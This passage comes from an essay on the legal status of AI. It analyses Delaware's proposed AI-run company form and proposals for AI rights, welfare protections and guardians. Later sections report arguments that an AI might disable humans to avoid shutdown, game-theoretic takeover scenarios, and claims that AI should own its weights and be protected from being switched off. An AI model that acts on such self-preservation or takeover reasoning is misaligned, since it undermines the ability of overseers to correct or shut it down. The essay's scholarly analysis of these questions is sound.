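An AIC would have several of the rights that come with legal personhood, including the right to own property and standing to sue, but the AI agent would have none of them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Nay runs Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. But the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so the agent could send reminders to a customer who hasn't paid but couldn't sue.

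The operating agreement between the member and the AIC also binds the agent, but the agent cannot enforce it. The member can change the agent's training and abilities, and must be able to terminate it. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but these protect the company rather than the agent, and they are hard to enforce when only the member can sue on the company's behalf.

The draft does call the agent a "person" in provisions about the manager. This wording lets a court treat the agent as knowing a fact or intending an act, but gives the agent no rights of its own. Like the fund that a Roman slave managed, the AIC serves its owner and the people who trade with it.

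### The capital test

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means that the AIC meets five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its particular business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount. Debts here include contingent ones, which depend on an uncertain event such as losing a lawsuit.
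- It holds at least the minimum amount in cash or securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Unlike Germany's minimum capital rule, this test applies continuously, and the AIC can't pay profits to the member if doing so would make it fail the test. But the draft does not require insurance against accidents.

### When the member has to pay

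An AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not owe them merely because it is the member. Claimants also can't argue that the AIC was just the member's tool, or that the member must answer for the AIC as an employer answers for its staff. The member loses this protection, or part of it, in four situations:

- The AIC failed the capital test when it caused the harm. Claimants may then use both of those arguments, but they still have to win them.
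- The member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law".
- The member caused or allowed business outside the statement of purpose, and knew or should have known it.
- The member's own conduct was unlawful under some other rule, for example because it carelessly chose an unsuitable agent.

Under the draft's broad definition, a violation is "willful" if whoever committed it should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. But the member must also have "used" the AIC to commit it. If the agent fixes prices with a competitor without being told to, the member could argue that it used the AIC only to sell goods. A court would then have to decide whether appointing an agent and leaving it unsupervised counts as using the AIC to commit the violation. The exceptions handle this kind of case poorly, and it could be common, since the point of an AIC is that nobody routinely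 supervises the agent.

### A harm of 10 million

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at 1 million. An AIC has assets of 3 million, including 1.2 million in cash, and debts of 1.5 million. Its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum by 500,000, and it meets the other conditions. The agent then causes an accident that does 10 million in harm.

Claims now total 11.5 million. If the member owes nothing more and all creditors share in proportion to their claims, the victim receives 10/11.5 of the 3 million, or about 2.6 million.

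However, the draft requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and it lets creditors enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC's assets would have to exceed 12.5 million, the total claims plus the minimum. The member would therefore owe the AIC just over 9.5 million, and the victim would recover everything. The member would get back about 1 million when the company closed. The member would therefore bear the whole 10 million, losing the 1.5 million that the AIC was worth before the accident and a net 8.5 million of new money.

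| Reading of the draft | New money from the member | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The member's protection holds, and all creditors share equally | 0 | about 2.6 million |
| The member's protection holds, but the other creditors have security and come first | 0 | 1.5 million |
| Creditors can enforce the duty to add capital, and the member can pay | 9.5 million | 10 million |
| Creditors can enforce the duty, but the member has only 2 million | 2 million | about 4.3 million |

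The member's lawyers would have several arguments for the first reading. The draft frees the member from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". This protection would rarely help if the member had to match every large debt with new capital. The draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware that limited liability was the incentive to join the trial. Once an AIC has dissolved, its remaining creditors can claim from the member only what the member received from the AIC after dissolution. On this reading, the member must add capital to cover ordinary trading losses while the AIC stays in business, but after a disaster could close the AIC instead.

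The victim's lawyers would point out that the draft protects a member from debts it would owe "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". They would argue that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation, which the member owes to the AIC, and that it arose when the accident happened, before the member could close the company. They could add that the creditors' right to enforce this duty would be of little use if it disappeared whenever the AIC could not pay them.

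A court would probably try to preserve some protection, since the drafters clearly meant to provide it. But the duty's wording is plain enough that the victim could win, so a company can't tell whether it is risking only the money it puts in or everything it owns. The drafters could settle this by adding one sentence on whether the duty covers liability for accidents.

The victim can also argue that the AIC did not meet the requirement to have enough capital for its particular business. If the business could foreseeably cause 10 million of harm, the AIC's own 1.5 million may never have been enough. William Carlton relied on having met the legal minimum with his taxi companies, but the member could not, because Delaware's test requires both the minimum and sufficient capital.

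Even a victim who wins these arguments can collect only what the member has. An investor could form an LLC with $2 million to serve as the member, and the LLC's limited liability would protect the rest of the investor's wealth. The draft law requires proof that the applicant is adequately capitalised, but it defines that term only for AICs. It also does not require the member to keep a particular amount of money after admission. The committee could set such requirements as conditions when it approves an application.

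### What the agent knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on a state of mind. Suppose an AIC that sells used vans has an inspection report describing one van's brakes as faulty, but the agent tells the buyer the brakes are sound. To prove fraud, the buyer normally has to show that the seller knew the statement was false, and the AIC might reply that software doesn't know anything.

The draft deals with this reply through two presumptions. The first is that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The second is that the agent intended its acts and every consequence an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. The buyer therefore doesn't have to prove what went on inside the software. The AIC may be able to rebut a presumption, but the draft leaves open what evidence would be enough.

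The presumption about knowledge is very broad, because an agent trained on much of the public internet can arguably derive millions of facts, such as an obscure safety notice about a part in the van. No court would assume that a human manager knew all of them. So an AIC could be liable where an ordinary company would not be, which partly makes up for the lack of a human manager to question.

Neither presumption applies to the member. The presumptions make it easier to win a judgment against the AIC, but they don't add to the money available to pay it.

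Under the draft, everyone except the member is also presumed to know what is in the AIC's public filings. That is reasonable for a supplier, but a pedestrian hit by the AIC's delivery van would have had no reason to read them.

### Stopping the agent and seeing its records

Every applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent when the trial ends, or earlier if officials withdraw permission. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity.

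The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the law or is about to. The Secretary can also do this if there is harm to the interests of the state or its residents. The member can appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor, the attorney general or the Secretary of State can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital or acting outside its purpose.

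Dissolving a company doesn't stop its software from running, so the sworn statement about termination is an important safeguard. The draft doesn't require the applicant to demonstrate that the shutdown works, but the committee could make this a condition of admission.

The public would see little of the trial. The public register would list an AIC's name, member and purpose. But the draft exempts the records that companies submit to the committee, including their regular reports, from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members must keep them confidential. Officials may share records with other agencies, grand juries and state auditors. The committee may publish interim reports, but the only report it must publish is a final one, within six months of the end of the last test.

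The draft doesn't require the committee to tell the public when an agent has caused an accident, or which rules its owner is exempt from. Companies have good reasons to keep their software and business plans confidential, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't learn these facts. When Governor Matt Meyer launched the initiative that led to the draft, he promised that it would prioritise "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight", according to Delaware News.

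An injured person could still use ordinary court procedure to demand the agent's records from the AIC, but the records might no longer exist. Members have to keep them for only two years after leaving the trial, whereas people can bring some claims against a dissolved AIC up to three years after it publishes notice of its closure.

### The case for the AIC

Supporters argue that AI agents already do business and that the law should give people someone to sue. Patrick Callahan, chair of the committee that proposed the draft, cited Morgan Stanley, which he said was letting AI agents use stock-trading platforms. According to Spotlight Delaware, he told a meeting in June that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that an AIC would be a "defined target" for damages, with capital to pay them and a record of its actions. They think a ban would fail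 and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if it had no accountable legal home in the United States.

Whether victims gain from being able to sue an AIC depends on who would otherwise be liable. A funded AIC would clearly help people harmed by software that has no identifiable owner. But people harmed by a bank's trading agent can already sue the bank, which has far more money than an AIC would. They might collect less if the bank moved the agent into an AIC.

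The bank could do something similar today by putting the agent in an ordinary subsidiary, but the AIC looks better by comparison. A Delaware LLC has no minimum capital, no duty to record everything its software does and no presumptions that help a victim. Yet the AIC's stricter rules would apply only to companies that choose the new form. Those companies would get exemptions from state rules, legal certainty that an agent may manage the business, and limited liability that is harder to challenge while they meet the capital test. People who want to avoid the courts would have no reason to apply, so the draft would do little to keep them from going offshore.

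Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Application fees should roughly cover the cost of running the trial, so taxpayers would pay little. The larger burden would fall on anyone whose losses exceed what an AIC and its member can pay, and on people who lose the protection of a rule the committee waives.

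### Critics and Congress

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) objected that the two people making the public case for the AIC were the official who would run the trial and the head of Norm Ai, a firm that had helped to design it. Norm Ai leads a partnership with the state that is developing the framework for companies to take part. It also sells compliance software, so it could gain from a law that creates new compliance duties. This is a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that Norm Ai wrote the legal text. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the draft.

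The Next Web called limited liability "a gift" to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Baker's criticism is persuasive if the member is still protected after a large accident. But if creditors can enforce the duty to add capital, the protection may be too weak to attract anyone.

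The supporters have also said little about which businesses would be too dangerous for an AIC to run. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled, said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do this in practice. Except for banking, the draft leaves such limits to the committee and to other laws that still apply.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer. He asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, TechSpot reported. The committee's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing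 the letter and does not seem to have published an answer since.

### Where the bill stands

The AIC does not yet exist in law. Nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature when Quinn reported on it on November 19, 2026, and the June text was still the current version. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who helped study the plan, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

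If the bill passes, the trial would begin within six months of enactment and last 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. If officials took the full six months to start the trial, it would end when the act expired, and the legislature might have to decide whether to keep the AIC before receiving the committee's final report.

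## Which of these devices would work for AI systems

Giving AI systems legal status could serve two different purposes. It could ensure that someone able to pay is liable for what the systems do, which is the stated aim of Delaware's AIC. Or it could protect an AI system that turns out to have interests of its own. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could grant AI legal personhood but none has to, and that all should refrain for now because neither purpose yet justifies it.

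Holding an AI system accountable can conflict with protecting it. To hold it accountable, creditors must be able to seize what it owns. But if it owns the computers it runs on, protecting it could mean preventing creditors from seizing them.

The older devices are also harder to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as one system, a fine may not affect a system, its developer profits from it, and training shapes what it says about itself.

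### What counts as one system

An elephant or a river is easy to count. With an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude, the holder of a right could be any of three things:

- the weights, the file of numbers that training produces
- a running copy, which uses the weights for one conversation or task
- the persona, the character that users recognise, which can continue when the developer replaces the weights

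Suppose a law gave an AI system the right to continued existence. If the right belonged to the weights, the developer could satisfy it by keeping a file. If it belonged to each running copy, ending a conversation might violate it, and a busy service would end millions of conversations a day. If it belonged to the persona, the developer could delete old weights but might need permission to change the character.

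Easy copying causes the most trouble for rights that the law grants to each individual. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that AI systems with the vote would quickly outweigh all human voters. To outvote a town of 20,000 voters, a developer would need only 20,001 copies. Allowing one vote for each set of weights wouldn't help much, because a little extra training produces a new set.

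Property is easier to handle, because if an AI system with $1 million makes 1,000 copies of itself, they still have only $1 million between them. But limited liability multiplies with the number of entities, as William Carlton showed with his ten taxi companies. A minimum capital rule like Delaware's makes it more expensive to add companies, since each one needs its own money.

Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that software which people can copy, reset and restore can never be conscious or have moral status. But copying only makes a system hard to count; it doesn't rule out suffering. If a farmer could restore a hen from a backup, her broken breastbone would still have hurt. Hoel and Aguirre make a narrower and better argument, that human personhood rests on a single consciousness that lasts over time, and that even a conscious AI would probably lack this, especially when it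 works as a swarm. Their argument is a reason to withhold a person's rights from AI systems, but it doesn't justify cruelty to them, because a victim of cruelty only needs to be able to suffer.

### Whether a fine affects the system

An AI system today owns nothing, so its owner pays any fine. This works well when the owner can prevent the harm. Akey and Appel found that plants polluted more once their parent companies were less likely to be liable.

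Making the AI itself liable could remove that pressure. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons as liability shields. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the governments, and English courts held that the governments did not owe its debts. Chesterman adds that making a self-driving car pay for its accidents would be "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

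Giving the car a bank account would help its victims, but it might not change how the car behaves. A fine deters a system only if money would advance the system's goals and the system expects to keep running long enough to spend it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that threats add little when an AI already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it. A developer can also change the system's goals, so an order to retrain it may prevent more harm than a fine.

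Existing law can hold an AI's owner liable without calling the AI a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a brief from the Institute for Family Studies, favors treating AI as a product. If a court sees an AI as too independent for that, the brief suggests borrowing from cases about animals. The common law generally makes the keeper of a wild animal pay for the harm it does, even though the animal acts on its own and however careful the keeper was. A similar rule for AI would make the person who chose to use it liable, though the victim could still go unpaid if the owner had no money or insurance.

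### Who could speak for it

The developer knows the system best but has the worst conflict of interest. It earns money from the system's work, pays to keep it running and decides when to retire it. The conflict was milder in *Mullick*, where every manager of a household deity had a stake in its location, so the Privy Council wanted a disinterested person to represent the deity.

Developers may also claim rights for AI to protect themselves. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability law didn't apply because the company provided a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. Another developer,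 xAI, has told a federal court that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model.

Users can have conflicts of interest too. Someone attached to a chatbot's persona may want it kept running unchanged, regardless of the effect on the system. An independent guardian would avoid these conflicts but would have trouble getting information. The Whanganui River's guardian can inspect the river without a company's permission, while an AI system's guardian would need access to weights, training records and technical staff, much of which developers treat as trade secrets.

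Unlike a river, an AI system can talk, so it could in principle instruct its own lawyer. But it would be hard to know how much weight to give those instructions.

### What a guardian could find out

Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025), a social media thread, the model was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise such interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value particular models.

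A guardian could easily act on both requests. But the training that made the model polite and helpful may also have made it neutral about retirement, and different training might have made it plead to stay in service. The interview is therefore weak evidence of what, if anything, retirement means for the model.

Training can also remove complaints. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* that AI agents should have no more rights than his laptop, and that developers should stop them from saying they suffer. This may protect users from a false impression, but if every developer did it, a guardian could learn nothing from a system's lack of complaints.

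Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that tests alone can never settle whether an AI experiences anything, because someone always has to interpret the results. Tests on animals need interpreting too, and Parliament still extended protection to octopuses after Jonathan Birch's review. But octopuses did not learn from human descriptions of pain to avoid places where they have been hurt or to tend their wounds. A language model has learned from an enormous number of these descriptions, so what it says about pain is much weaker evidence. Researchers might do better to study features that training did not target, such as patterns of activity inside the model, though these also need interpreting.

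In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have morally significant agency. They recommend that developers act before the question is settled by acknowledging the issue, assessing their systems for signs of these capacities, and preparing policies for treating those systems appropriately. They do not claim that any current system definitely has interests, and they warn against caring too much about systems that have none as well as too little about systems that do.

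This argument is persuasive for precautions that take little money or effort, since little is lost if the AI turns out to feel nothing. It gives much less support to expensive ones, such as keeping every old model in service, because people would certainly have to pay for them and the AI might not benefit.

### Duties on humans

Of the earlier devices, laws like the cruelty statutes need the fewest changes, because they don't require an AI system to own property, appoint a lawyer or count as a person. No legislature has passed one for AI, but Anthropic has adopted some protections voluntarily.

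In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, to interview models when it retires them, and to preserve a report. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary written at the time of the promise, says the promised steps go further than any its author had seen at other AI companies.

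Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) then announced rules, effective November 12, on how users treat its models. The rules forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as Shanklin reported in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). Ordinary frustration, criticism and legitimate testing remain acceptable. According to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026), the main sanction is that Claude can end the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets the company warn users or cut off their access for breaking any of its rules.

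These rules resemble Richard Martin's act of 1822 against cruelty to horses and cattle. Both target needless cruelty and leave ordinary use alone, and much depends on who decides what is needless. State cruelty laws in America left much of that decision to farmers by exempting customary practices.

Martin's Act let any witness take a driver to a magistrate, whereas only Anthropic can enforce its abuse policy, and it can repeal the policy whenever it likes. The act also applied to people who made their living from horses, while the policy applies to Anthropic's customers and leaves the company free to train, test and retire its models as it sees fit.

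Anthropic's promise to keep weights does bind the company, and keeping them costs little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but doubts that it protects models directly. A stored file isn't running, and whether storage is good for the AI depends partly on whether the AI is the file, the running copy or the persona. The promise would also end with the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the weights, unless it had already put a copy in a trust.

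A statute could extend such duties to developers and let a public inspector enforce them, but it would have to define harm. That would be difficult because nobody knows whether retraining hurts a language model, whereas lawmakers knew that whipping hurt a horse.

### An advisory committee

Britain's committee on animal sentience would also be easy to copy. Ministers must answer its reports but need not follow them. A version for AI would cost little, and the government could change its policy as the evidence improved.

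Two problems are specific to AI. Many of the people who understand the systems best work for developers or depend on them for access, so the committee would need rules on conflicts of interest. AI also changes faster than animals do, and a developer may replace a model several times during a two-year review.

### A guardian with a fund

New Zealand's arrangement for the Whanganui River offers more protection because the guardian has funding, owes a duty to the river and publishes its accounts. A legislature could set up a similar office for AI and fund it with a levy on developers.

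The office could be a legal person while the AI remained property, which Kurki would call indirect personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that river laws already work this way, since the river is an object and the legal person is an organisation connected with it. This doesn't fit the Whanganui act, which makes Te Awa Tupua itself the legal person and counts the river's water and bed as part of it.

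Choosing the guardian would be harder than it was in New Zealand. The iwi's relationship with the river went back centuries and did not depend on the Crown. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are its developer and its users, who both have their own interests. A court could instead appoint an independent professional, as one did for the unborn children in the Longleat case.

The guardian would also lack a standard for the AI's welfare. People restoring a river can try to bring back the clear water and fish it once had. An AI system has no earlier healthy condition, and its developer chose much of what it now prefers. Suppose a developer trains a model to want constant work. Should the guardian secure that work for the model or object to the training? The Whanganui act doesn't settle this, and neither does trust law, which assumes that beneficiaries' interests exist before the trustee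 starts managing them.

### A company with required capital

A company run by AI addresses only accountability. It can give victims a named defendant, a pool of assets and a public record of the company's owners. Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create company structures for AI if the limits on liability were transparent and followed the usual rules. He would rather start with traceable software, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security.

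Using the company form for AI systems would let owners leave losses to others, which encourages them to take more risk, as it does in existing companies. Delaware's capital test may not prevent this, so compulsory insurance would also be useful.

Dissolving an AI-run company doesn't switch off its software. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) is therefore too quick to argue that, because a state can dissolve any company it has created, AI-run companies pose no special problem of control. A state would also need a rule like Delaware's, under which applicants must swear that they can terminate their agents.

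Hoel objects that an AI running a company would inherit the rights companies have won, including the right to spend money on elections. This overstates the AI's legal position in the AIC, where the company would hold the rights and only its human-controlled owner could sue. But an agent that decides how to spend the company's money could get much of the practical benefit of those rights. Montana's difficulties suggest that lawmakers would find it hard to take that power away later.

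### Contract and property rights for the AI itself

Salib and Goldstein want to give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, because they think this would make humans safer. Their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. It concerns future systems that match humans at most work, carry out long-term plans and have goals that partly conflict with ours.

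They use game theory to argue that present law pushes humans and AI towards conflict. The numbers below are illustrative, not theirs. Each side can stay peaceful or try to disable the other permanently. Each cell gives the humans' payoff first, then the AI's.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed peaceful.

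Salib and Goldstein think protecting an AI from arbitrary shutdown would not solve the problem, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from such a right. Suppose the right moves one unit from humans to the AI when both are peaceful, so that humans get 2 and the AI gets 4. Humans then have even more reason to attack. They also cannot credibly promise to keep honouring the right as AI systems become more capable.

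Trade, by contrast, can benefit both sides. An AI might provide a cancer drug in return for computing power to use for its own goals. If a long series of such deals raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because the attack would yield only 4.

In this example, however, attacking is still the best response to an attack. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but each side first needs a reason to expect it. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the AI became strong enough to gain 6 by seizing everything, trade worth 5 would no longer restrain it. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better than humans at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to them. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the gains will exceed what the AI could take by force, or that humans will earn enough to live on. Salib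 and Goldstein accept that these rights would not remove all risk of catastrophe.

The proposal would help with deterrence, because an AI with property has something to lose. It would also place a large burden on developers, who now own their systems and everything the systems earn. If an AI could sell its work to any buyer, investors would lose much of what they had paid for. To enforce an AI's contract, a court would have to know which copies of the AI the contract binds.

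*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that an AI might seize control mainly because humans can turn it off, and that AI systems would also want legal protection from each other. But if nobody can take these assets, an injured person can't collect from them, so an AI whose wealth consisted mostly of its own computers would be judgment-proof.

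### Full personhood

Alexander, Simon and Pinard distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve, from natural persons, whom it only recognises and whose rights rest on facts about what they are. They argue that treating all future AI systems as objects will make the law incoherent, for example when people want to marry companion robots, free them or leave them money. Pet trusts show that the law can handle an inheritance without making the recipient a person. Marriage and emancipation would be harder to accommodate, but a legislature could refuse to allow either.

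Natural personhood for AI raises the most serious safety objection. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned early in 2026 that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. Alexander and Simon answer that switching a system off differs from deleting it, because the system can resume later if its operator saves the weights and current state. American law already lets officials confine people for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment, subject to review. Alexander and Simon conclude that a mandatory off-switch would be lawful even if some future AI had a fundamental right to exist, though permanent deletion might not be. They do not propose such rights for current systems.

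This is a good answer to the claim that rights and off-switches are incompatible, but it leaves practical difficulties. Officials would have to suspend a system before its hearing, and a judge might later order them to restart it even if they still considered it dangerous. Thousands of suspended copies could each ask for a hearing. Alexander and Simon also suggest that a system with rights might accept suspension more readily than one facing deletion, but that depends on whether it trusts courts to turn it back on.

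Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any right would lead to more rights, until humans lost control. They argue that people sympathise with AI more easily than with companies, and that an AI can campaign for itself. The Future of Life Institute, of which Aguirre is president, distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which it says excludes voting and free speech, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens. But American companies have already won free speech rights in court.

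Other entities have not gained rights the way companies did. Roman slaves never gained a right to keep the funds they held, two centuries of cruelty laws have not made any animal a person in an American court, and the Whanganui River has gained no political rights. Companies had money, lawyers and a constitution that protected "any person", and an AI with its own property could hire lawyers too. The fear of expanding rights is therefore a strong argument against letting AI systems own wealth, but a weak one against laws that only forbid people to mistreat them.

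Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems, that developers register the systems, and that courts be able to read a record of the systems' decisions. These measures would help injured people, whatever one thinks of AI consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to use neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That would avoid creating interests the law would have to protect, but developers would first need to know which designs can't be conscious, and researchers don't yet agree on that.
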